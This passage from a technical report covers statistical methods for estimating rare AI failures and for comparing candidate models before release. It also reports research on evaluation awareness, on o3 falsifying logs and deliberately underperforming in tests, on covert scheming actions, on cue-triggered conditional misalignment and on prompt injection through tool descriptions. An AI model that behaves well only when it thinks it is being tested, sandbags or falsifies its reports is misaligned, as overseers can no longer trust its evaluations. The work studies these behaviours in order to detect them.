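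A provider can avoid some of this work if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider judges this separately for each systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks or people losing the ability to shut a model down. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared, or have passed the full risk assessment and been reported to the EU's AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

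For the new model, the provider must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant lightweight benchmarks. The provider may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- It knows of no difference in the model's design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or affordances (what the model can do or reach, such as tools) that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

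The provider also has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including measurement error.

If a model qualifies, the provider doesn't need to have independent outside evaluators test it, give such evaluators free access to it after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the provider is also exempt from the six-monthly report updates otherwise required for its most capable models. The provider still has to assess the risks itself, monitor the model in use and justify the classification to the AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

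The argument for this rule is strongest when the danger is misuse. If a new model can provide less information about making a biological weapon than one already available, releasing it probably adds little to what an attacker can do. New flagship models will rarely qualify because they usually score higher than their predecessors, so the rule will probably apply mainly to smaller models and minor variants. Repeating the whole assessment for each of these would take evaluators away from models that pose new risks.

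The argument is weaker when the danger comes from a model's tendencies. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a few thousand training examples made models misbehave across many subjects, and a benchmark of dangerous capabilities might not detect such a change. The condition on tendencies covers only known or reasonably suspected differences. The provider's own evaluations may reveal other differences, but the training-data forecasts described earlier show how hard they are to foresee.

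The benchmark condition also depends heavily on how large a margin counts as negligible. Suppose two models each answer 500 questions and get about half of them right. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If a provider treated every statistically insignificant increase as negligible, a model that was really 5 points more capable would pass about half the time.

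A stricter provider could require 95% confidence that the new model is no more than 2 points above the reference model. For an equally capable model to have an 80% chance of passing, each model would need to answer about 7,700 questions. Fewer questions would be enough if both models answer the same ones and tend to fail on the same ones. But some margin is necessary, because without one, a model exactly as capable as the reference would pass five independent benchmarks only about 3% of the time.

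Small margins could also add up. Samwald and colleagues require newer reference models to have completed the full assessment, but the text is unclear about whether a model that used these exemptions qualifies. If it does, the fifth in a series of models that each gain 2 points could score 10 points above the last one that outside evaluators tested. Models released before the code can serve as reference models without having gone through its assessment.

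None of OpenAI's results tests the rule directly. GPT-5.4 was presumably more capable than GPT-5.2 and so wouldn't have qualified, and most of the 20 failure modes are not systemic risks. Checking the rule would require finding pairs of released models that meet its conditions and comparing how they behaved in use. The exemptions make this harder because outside evaluators are no longer guaranteed access to the models whose similarity is in question.

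## How can failures too rare for the test be estimated?

A developer may test a candidate thoroughly and see no failures at all. This limits how common a failure can be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the developer runs N independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

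(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / N.

If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After a million trials without a failure, the limit is 3 per million. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10 million with the same confidence takes about 30 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 47 million trials in total to reach the same limit.

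These numbers hold only if the grader makes no mistakes. If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6 / N. If it also wrongly flags one response in 100,000, people will have to check about 300 false alarms in 30 million trials.

A test that finds no failures is also a poor way to compare candidates. Suppose one candidate fails once in 2 million conversations and another once in a billion. The first fails 500 times as often, but it has a 61% chance of completing a million test conversations without a failure.

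### OpenAI's detection threshold

A kind of failure that nobody has listed yet must occur more than once in a sample before auditors can be reasonably sure of discovering it. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the conversations contained no new kind of misalignment above a threshold rate. They assumed that their audit would detect any new failure mode that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten such modes. They set the threshold so that the total chance of missing one through bad luck in sampling was at most 5%, or 0.5% for each failure mode.

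If a failure mode is expected to occur 20 times, the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times is 0.5%. In about 700,000 conversations, that threshold is a rate of 20 / 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. The rule of three would give 0.43 per 100,000 for a single known failure mode that was never observed.

The audit found nothing new, which is consistent with the hypothesis but provides little evidence about rarer failures. A new failure mode that occurs once per 100,000 conversations would occur about seven times in a sample of this size, and fewer than ten times in 83% of such samples. Over ten million conversations, it would occur about 100 times.

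Little evidence supports the assumption that the audit misses nothing, apart from the case of calculator hacking, which is a fairly common failure. If the audit misses half of the failure modes that occur ten times or more, it has about an even chance of missing a new one that common, and collecting more conversations won't necessarily help.

### Testing risky prompts more often

*Stratified sampling* means dividing the traffic into groups, testing the failure-prone groups more heavily than their share of traffic, and then correcting the results for that imbalance. Williams and colleagues suggest that future deployment simulations could use it to estimate rare failures.

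| | Risky prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% |
| True failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected failures in a million random trials | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected failures in 500,000 trials of each group | 50 | 0.05 |

The true overall rate is 0.01 × 1/10,000 + 0.99 × 1/10,000,000, or about 1.1 per million. With random sampling, the developer has a 33% chance of seeing no failures at all. With stratified sampling, it will probably see about 50 failures on risky prompts and none on the others. Dividing 50 by a million would give a badly inflated rate, so the developer multiplies each group's measured rate by that group's share of traffic:

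0.01 × 50/500,000 + 0.99 × 0/500,000 = 1.0 per million.

This estimate is close to the true rate, but the test doesn't rule out a higher one. The developer knows the failure rate on risky prompts with a standard error of about 14%. For the other prompts, 500,000 clean trials only limit the rate to 6 per million, so the overall rate could still be about 7 per million. A random sample of a million trials with one failure would have given a tighter upper limit, about 4.7 per million. Stratified sampling helps most when the developer has some other reason to think that ordinary prompts are safe.

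It helps a lot in comparing candidates that differ on the risky prompts. If a second candidate fails on them twice as often as the first, the developer can expect 100 failures from it instead of 50, a difference about four times its standard deviation. With a million random trials for each candidate, the developer would expect about one failure from the first and two from the second, and chance could easily reverse that order.

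*Importance sampling* is the general version of this method. The developer draws situations from a convenient mix q(s) instead of the real mix p(s), and weights each failure by p(s) / q(s). In the example, a failure on a risky prompt has a weight of 0.02 and a failure on any other prompt has a weight of 1.98, so a single failure on an ordinary prompt would triple the estimate. The method works badly if many of the real failures have large weights, because the result then depends on whether the sample happens to include one.

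### Estimating an output that sampling never produces

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied *low-probability estimation*, which means estimating the chance of an output too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight types of random input. The task was to estimate how often a model would predict a particular next token (a word or part of a word). The true probabilities were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model about 4.3 billion times. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

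The importance-sampling methods calculate which changes to the input would make the target token more likely, sample more inputs with those changes, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. If they never sample an input that produces the target token, the estimate is zero.

The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, can produce an estimate without finding such an input. In its main version, the developer records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, splits each one into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may be false.

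Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary sampling. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer estimating a real failure won't have those true probabilities. They propose a way to score unadjusted estimates, including estimates of zero.

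Parulekar and Liu also tried reaching the rare event in stages. Suppose a tenth of all activations come within some distance of producing the target token, a tenth of those come closer still, and so on. If the sixth stage is producing the token, its probability is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million. At each stage, the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the others and varies the copies slightly, so it never has to sample anything rarer than one in ten.

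Which method came out ahead depended on how heavily the scoring punished underestimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

Under this rule, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Recombining activations tends to overestimate, so it can score better under such a rule. With roughly equal penalties, the staged method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer one. Overestimation doesn't change how candidates rank if it inflates every candidate's rate by the same factor. Estimates of zero are more dangerous, since a candidate could rank first only because the search failed on it.

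These experiments are far from safety testing, because the failures that worry developers involve whole responses or sequences of actions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies a staged search to full responses, including those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It estimates how often these two models would write extremely long responses, which waste computing power. The search needs only the model's replies, in some cases as few as 200.

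The method needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Response length provides one, but deleting a customer's database has no obvious intermediate stages. The prompts were also strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and a second model's vocabulary determined which strings could appear. The estimated probabilities changed substantially when Eshra and colleagues used a different second model. They describe the results as controlled measurements for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

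### Rare responses to a fixed prompt

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable response to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied responses to each request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once.

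To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by weakening the direction in its activations associated with refusal. They sampled responses from the unsafe version, graded them, and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write the same text. If P(x) and U(x) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe models write response x, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k responses is

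(1/k) × Σ [P(x) / U(x)] × h(x).

Suppose 200 of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 4,000 times less likely to write each of those 200. The original model's estimated rate of harmful responses is then 200/500 × 1/4,000, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses from the original model would usually produce no harmful ones.

The unsafe version has to stay close to the original model, or a few responses with huge weights will dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore tried different steering strengths, blended the two models' word choices, and sometimes switched back to the original model after the first few words. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the combination expected to give the least variable estimates.

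The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 samples contained a harmful response, and a developer needs the method most in those cases. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling.

Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer of the requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more of them after 1,000 samples per request. Llama wouldn't necessarily fail more often in deployment, because that also depends on how often a model fails on each request. For example, one model might fail 10% of the time on two of 100 requests and never on the others, while a second fails 0.1% of the time on all 100. After 10,000 samples per request, the second model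 will almost certainly have failed on all 100 requests and the first on only two. But if users make each request equally often, the first model fails twice as often overall, at 0.2% against 0.1%. Angell and colleagues' method estimates the probability of failure for each request, so a developer can calculate this average.

The average also has to cover the different ways users phrase a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the models. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Even if the other 24 rewordings never produced harm, the average across all 25 would be about 0.8%, roughly 8,000 times the original estimate.

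A developer can use this method on its own models, but outsiders need access to a model's internal numbers to use it. Angell and colleagues tested only single responses from models that don't reason before answering. They suggest extending the method to longer conversations by simulating the user. The estimate would then depend on how realistic the simulated user is.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

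A developer can also use prompts that came close to failing to forecast the results of a much larger sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in response to it. If p is this probability, they convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and plot the scores of the ten highest prompts against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. According to *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of maximums, the highest values follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which these points approach a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer prompts.

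Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴. A straight line in ψ means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds (from −6 to −4).

| Number of prompts | Forecast failure probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
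| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

The forecast is very sensitive to the few prompts that determine the line. If the worst prompt in the sample had failed once in 20,000 responses instead of once in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 1 in 160.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts was to produce a harmful response. In most of these tests, they calculated the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because this takes far less computation than sampling and grading whole responses. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and those from 900 prompts to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time.

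The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average factor of at least about 3,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

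In a smaller test that sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. The probabilities in that test were much larger, which probably made them easier to forecast.

The worst prompt's probability isn't a deployment rate. To find the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once, Jones and colleagues combine all the probabilities:

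1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk based on 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of 20. These forecasts may be accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a near certainty, but they are too inaccurate for applying a tight limit.

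Jones and colleagues made forecasts for scales up to about a thousand times larger than their samples. They expect the method to work at even larger scales, but haven't tested it there.

### When candidates' intervals overlap

Two candidates can differ clearly even if their 95% intervals overlap. Suppose one fails 50 times in 500,000 risky trials and another fails 75 times. Their intervals, about 37 to 66 failures and 59 to 94 failures, overlap. But the difference of 25 has a standard deviation of about 11, so two equally safe candidates would differ by at least this much only about 2.5% of the time. The developer should therefore calculate an interval for the difference.

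More trials on risky prompts narrow that interval only for risky prompts. In the earlier example, one candidate failed on them twice as often as the other, which added 1 failure per million to its overall rate. If each candidate has completed 500,000 ordinary trials without a failure, either could still fail on up to 6 ordinary prompts per million. The developer can therefore say which candidate is safer on risky prompts, but needs a further assumption to say which is safer overall.

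Sampling from an unsafe version of the model can also show which of two candidates is safer when ordinary sampling can't. It needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so the same number of responses gives confidence intervals three to four and a half times narrower. Since rewording a request can change the probability of a harmful response a thousandfold, the developer would learn more from testing many wordings of each request than from measuring one wording very precisely. Both candidates should be tested on the same wordings.

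Extreme-value forecasts are the least suited to close comparisons, and Jones and colleagues' method doesn't produce uncertainty intervals. In their closest test of choosing between models, they forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku would write the more effective harmful request for an attacker, given the same computing budget. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. A developer could reasonably act on a very large forecast gap between candidates, but should treat a twofold or even tenfold gap as a tie.

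If the lower limit on one candidate's failure rate is above the upper limit on another's for the same prompts, the second candidate is safer on those prompts. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR, describes a "propensity bound", a mathematical lower bound that researchers calculate by sampling from a separate model. They used it to search for rare behaviours, including a case in which a Qwen model encouraged a distressed user to self-harm. A low lower limit doesn't show that a candidate is safe, because the search may have missed the failure.

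### Triggers missing from the sample

Suppose one prompt in a million contains an unusual phrase that always makes the model fail. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including such a prompt. The ten worst prompts in the sample will almost certainly fail for other reasons, so an extreme-value forecast based on them can't account for this failure. Over ten million prompts, the model would fail this way about ten times.

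Better sampling could eventually find that phrase, because real users already write it. But none of these methods can account for a triggering input that is missing from the sampled distribution altogether, for example because it depends on a tool that the previous model didn't have. Stratified and importance sampling can correct the weight of a rare situation, but only if the sample includes examples of it. Angell and colleagues' method estimates risks only for the prompts it receives. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution.

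Wu and Hilton suggest a partial remedy for models that behave well only when they believe they are being tested. A developer could define a distribution that gives every possible deployment input at least a small probability, then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on those inputs. Activation extrapolation might give an estimate even if the developer never finds an input that triggers the failure. The estimate wouldn't be the failure rate in deployment, because the developer would have chosen the inputs' probabilities instead of observing them. Nobody has shown that such estimates work on a large model.

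## How do the predictions fail when conditions change?

If some kinds of request become more common after release, a developer can reweight the test results to match. This works only if the test covered every kind of request and the candidate behaves in use as it did in the test. Failures of either condition tend to affect one candidate much more than another, so they can reverse a ranking.

### Equal scores from different models

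Two models can get the same test score after learning different things. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently on other data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The models may have the same data and code and differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

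*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case from video games. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. Running right and seeking the coin earn the same score on those levels, so no amount of testing on them can tell the two apart.

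The same thing can happen with language models. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times on the same data with different random seeds. The data contained about 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and they added an instruction during training to keep the model from taking on his character. In a test without any such instruction, seven of the ten models gave Hitler's name as their own in at most 1% of answers. But with a harmless instruction to be funny when role-playing, some of the models never gave his name and others gave it up to 90% of the time.

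*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a more reassuring pattern in image recognition. Models that did better on familiar images usually did better on unfamiliar ones too, whatever their design, training time or amount of training data. The pattern was strong for satellite and wildlife photographs but weaker for tissue samples and some artificially distorted images.

Both findings can be true, because a strong correlation across many different models may be weak among a few similar ones. Suppose that familiar and unfamiliar scores have a correlation ρ across a broad group, and that the finalists' familiar scores vary only *k* times as much as the whole group's. If the scatter around the line stays the same, the correlation among the finalists is

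kρ / √(1 − ρ² + k²ρ²).

If scores under the old and new conditions have a correlation of ρ = 0.95 across a broad group of systems, and the standard deviation of the finalists' old scores is a tenth of the broad group's (k = 0.1), the correlation among the finalists is only 0.29. If the scores are normally distributed, about 90% of pairs in the broad group would keep their order under the new conditions, compared with only 59% of pairs of finalists.

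Later safety studies roughly fit this pattern. Deniz and colleagues tested models that varied widely, and the models' ranking on the fixed refusal tests mostly held on new harmful requests. Successive OpenAI models are more alike, and when Williams and colleagues replayed old public conversations with them, the results only weakly predicted which of two models was better.

A developer can look for underspecification by training the same candidate several times with different seeds and comparing the copies under conditions the selection test didn't cover. If the copies behave differently, passing the selection test doesn't determine how the model behaves under those conditions. This is affordable for a small fine-tuning run but not for a whole frontier model. Højmark and colleagues give a model contrasting beliefs and measure whether it seeks reward. If its behaviour follows what it believes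 a grader rewards, its good scores may not carry over to settings without that grader.

### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Training on a mixture of good and bad examples can teach a model to behave well or badly depending on cues. A test without the cues for bad behaviour will then measure only the good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, and found it after each of three common fixes for emergent misalignment.

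In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Most of the other experiments used the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the same eight questions, none of them about code.

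| Fine-tuning data | Model | Without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chats | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | about 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

For the chat mixtures and the later harmless training, the cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a code template. For the teaching data, it was a note that the question was for a class. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with the code template, so that cue alone doesn't explain the results.

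The evidence is much stronger for some fixes than for others. Mixing in harmless chats hid the problem. Harmless training afterwards removed nearly all of it, leaving it in 0.41% of answers, or about 10 in 2,400. The teaching data had little effect on GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time even with the cue. But for GPT-4.1, the earlier finding that such data is mostly harmless evidently depended on how the researchers asked the questions.

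The remaining fix, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as expected. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used it in training production models. They tested it with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When the training instruction reappeared, GPT-4.1 misbehaved 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's answers and 11.6% if it had learned from its own, as in reinforcement learning. After it learned from its own answers, instructions that merely resembled the original had no effect. In a similar comparison, learning from its own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so a developer can't assume that a fix for one candidate will work on another.

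These fine-tuning experiments were small and used far more bad data than a developer would knowingly include, and the fixes still reduced misbehaviour even when the cue was present. But it is risky to choose between candidates using the standard questions, because one trained on clean data and one that learned from a mixture could both score close to zero. The developer might then pick the second because it is slightly cheaper or more capable.

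Developers can build tests from their own training data by adding its recurring formats, subjects and standing instructions to ordinary safety questions, then comparing the candidate's answers with those of the model before fine-tuning. If one of these cues causes misbehaviour 22% of the time, 12 answers are enough for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. At 0.41%, it takes about 730 answers for each cue, which is a lot if the data contains thousands of possible cues. Replayed conversations would include the common cues, such as requests for code, without anyone having to guess them.

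### Candidates that recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can tell tests from real use. They gave separate copies of the model complete records of its work and asked whether each record came from a test. They also used graders to search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task.

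| | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The copies mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations they misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing homework.

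Replayed conversations looked much more like real use, with all three rates within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. But Williams and colleagues made this comparison by using GPT-5.2 to replay its own conversations. A new candidate might detect something odd in a conversation whose earlier replies came from a different model.

The figures of 98.9–100% measure GPT-5.2's ability to identify tests when asked. They don't show that it noticed the test while doing the task, or that it acted differently as a result. In the worst case, a model would notice every test that it could identify when asked, and would never misbehave when it thought it was being tested. GPT-5.2's real rate of misbehaviour would then be at least 86 times its rate in the test (94.6% / 1.1%). The actual distortion could be anywhere between zero and that amount.

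A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it noticed it was being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. When the institute asked after each task, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of tasks in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

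Looking inside the model hasn't solved this either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a direction in the activations of six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary chats better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign in their wording that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which responses would show one. The signal may also partly reflect style and subject, because the test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from public conversations.

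Donnelly and colleagues ran a more direct check. They trained a Qwen model to add a particular symbol to its answer when it judged that a prompt was a test, without mentioning the subject in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for reading the model's activations, but none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

The best evidence comes from experiments that change whether a model believes it is being tested and then measure its behaviour. *Value Leakage* (2026) studies whether models' own values bias their answers. Adding a note that the task was an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all the models. The paper also argues that the models had mostly not suspected a test without the note, because if they had, the note would have made no difference. This is good evidence that models can behave better when they know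 they are being tested, and some evidence that they don't always know.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR's website, describes a similar experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing some internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Those features may have other functions, so reduced awareness of the test may not explain all of the increase in misbehavior.

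Other experiments found smaller or less consistent effects. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that changing test awareness significantly affects safety, but that the effect varies between models. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study of open reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety. A developer therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that every candidate is a little less safe than its score suggests.

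In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3 through training meant to improve its capabilities. The share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Misbehaviour often stayed as common as before. The table shows what happened on two of the tests between the end of that training and o3's release.

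| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

On both tests, misbehaviour moved in the same direction as metagaming. If metagaming simply made o3 behave well, the two would have moved in opposite directions. But the training before release changed many other things, and the fall on the first test could mean o3 had learned to act better or just to stop writing such thoughts down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

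OpenAI trained o3 to reason about rules against scheming, and the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company warns that the new version may also be better at recognising tests. A developer would have good reason to prefer the new version, but shouldn't expect the same thirtyfold drop in covert actions in real use.

Removing a model's remarks about being tested doesn't necessarily stop it from behaving differently during tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models they had trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After they eliminated every detected remark about testing, the gap in style between test and ordinary use was still 7 percentage points in one model and 65 in another. Because this difference was trained in, the result shows that models can adapt to tests without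 mentioning them, but it doesn't show that this is common.

For now, the most practical check is to run each candidate on the same tasks with and without a note that the task is a test, as in *Value Leakage*, and compare its behaviour. If the note greatly reduces one candidate's misbehaviour, that candidate's scores on recognisable tests deserve less trust than the other candidates' scores. The check is imperfect because a model may also treat the note as a request to be careful.

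### When the attack or the situation changes

Developers often test agents for prompt injection through only one part of the agent's interface. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) placed the same malicious text in either a tool's results or its description. They tested 13 models on four sets of tasks, covering banking, Slack, travel and office work.

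Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order when attacks came through descriptions instead of tool results. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was about 0.10, so one was almost useless as a guide to the other. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool results and 74.6% through descriptions. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. A developer who tested only tool results would have preferred Gemini-3-Flash by a wide margin.

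The count of 35 is less informative than these two examples. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found that in its own data on different attacks, chance alone would have produced more reversals than were observed, because models with similar scores easily swap places. But chance can't explain a 66-point rise in one model and a 48-point fall in another. Most of the 13 models were much less sensitive to the change. Testing only tool results understated a model's worse rate by a mean of 9.1 points but a median of 1.4.

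Part of this weakness is predictable. Sakib and colleagues used three sets of tasks to find which of two places each model was weaker in, then checked whether it was also weaker there on a fourth set. It was in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%). A developer could therefore test both places on a few kinds of task and concentrate on the weaker one for other kinds. That wouldn't reveal anything about an untested third place.

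The right action can also change while the model's options stay the same. Isolating a server, for instance, may become the safe choice once an attack is destroying the data on it. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) gave 12 models 351 multiple-choice safety scenarios, first as written and then with an update that made the usual answer harmful. After the update, models that had chosen the usual answer kept it 32.4% of the time on average, compared with 15.1% on similar questions about everyday common sense.

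Scores on the original scenarios did not predict which models would adapt. On 125 scenarios about limited resources, all 12 models scored between 91% and 98%, a spread no wider than chance would produce with that many questions. After the update, the share of unchanged answers ranged from 13.7% for Qwen3-32B to 90.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B often seemed unable to do the task at all, but the next-highest share was still 51.6%. Across all the scenarios, the published figures give a rank correlation of about +0.3 between accuracy and failure to adapt. More accurate models may therefore have been slightly worse at adapting, but 12 models are too few to tell.

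It is sometimes reasonable for a model to keep following a rule after being told that conditions have changed. An update that describes a normally dangerous action as safe could be a trick, and some models rejected the updates for that reason. Choi and Kwon tested only cases with clear consequences, and human reviewers found the cause and effect sound in 94.3% of a sample. A developer still has to decide how readily an agent should believe such updates, because a model that adapts easily may also be easier to deceive.

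Adding a separate safety filter won't necessarily help. Choi and Kwon wrote 24 agent scenarios in which following the usual rule would be catastrophic. Standard filters, which judge an action without considering the situation, caught none of them, while a checker that also considered the situation caught all 24. The set is small and was written for this purpose, but it gives developers an easy kind of test that uses pairs of scenarios differing in one fact and having different safe answers.

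### Choosing by a rule that worked on known attacks

A developer can release several models and use a *router*, which reads each request and sends it to whichever model seems safest for it. Bhatti and Vaddina tested whether routers, and the simpler rule of always using the model with the best record, still work on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

The main data came from HELM Safety and covered 44 models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories. Models were chosen and the router was fitted on some categories, then both were scored on others. The table gives the share of requests that led to harmful output.

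| Models available | Best model in hindsight | Model chosen in advance | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
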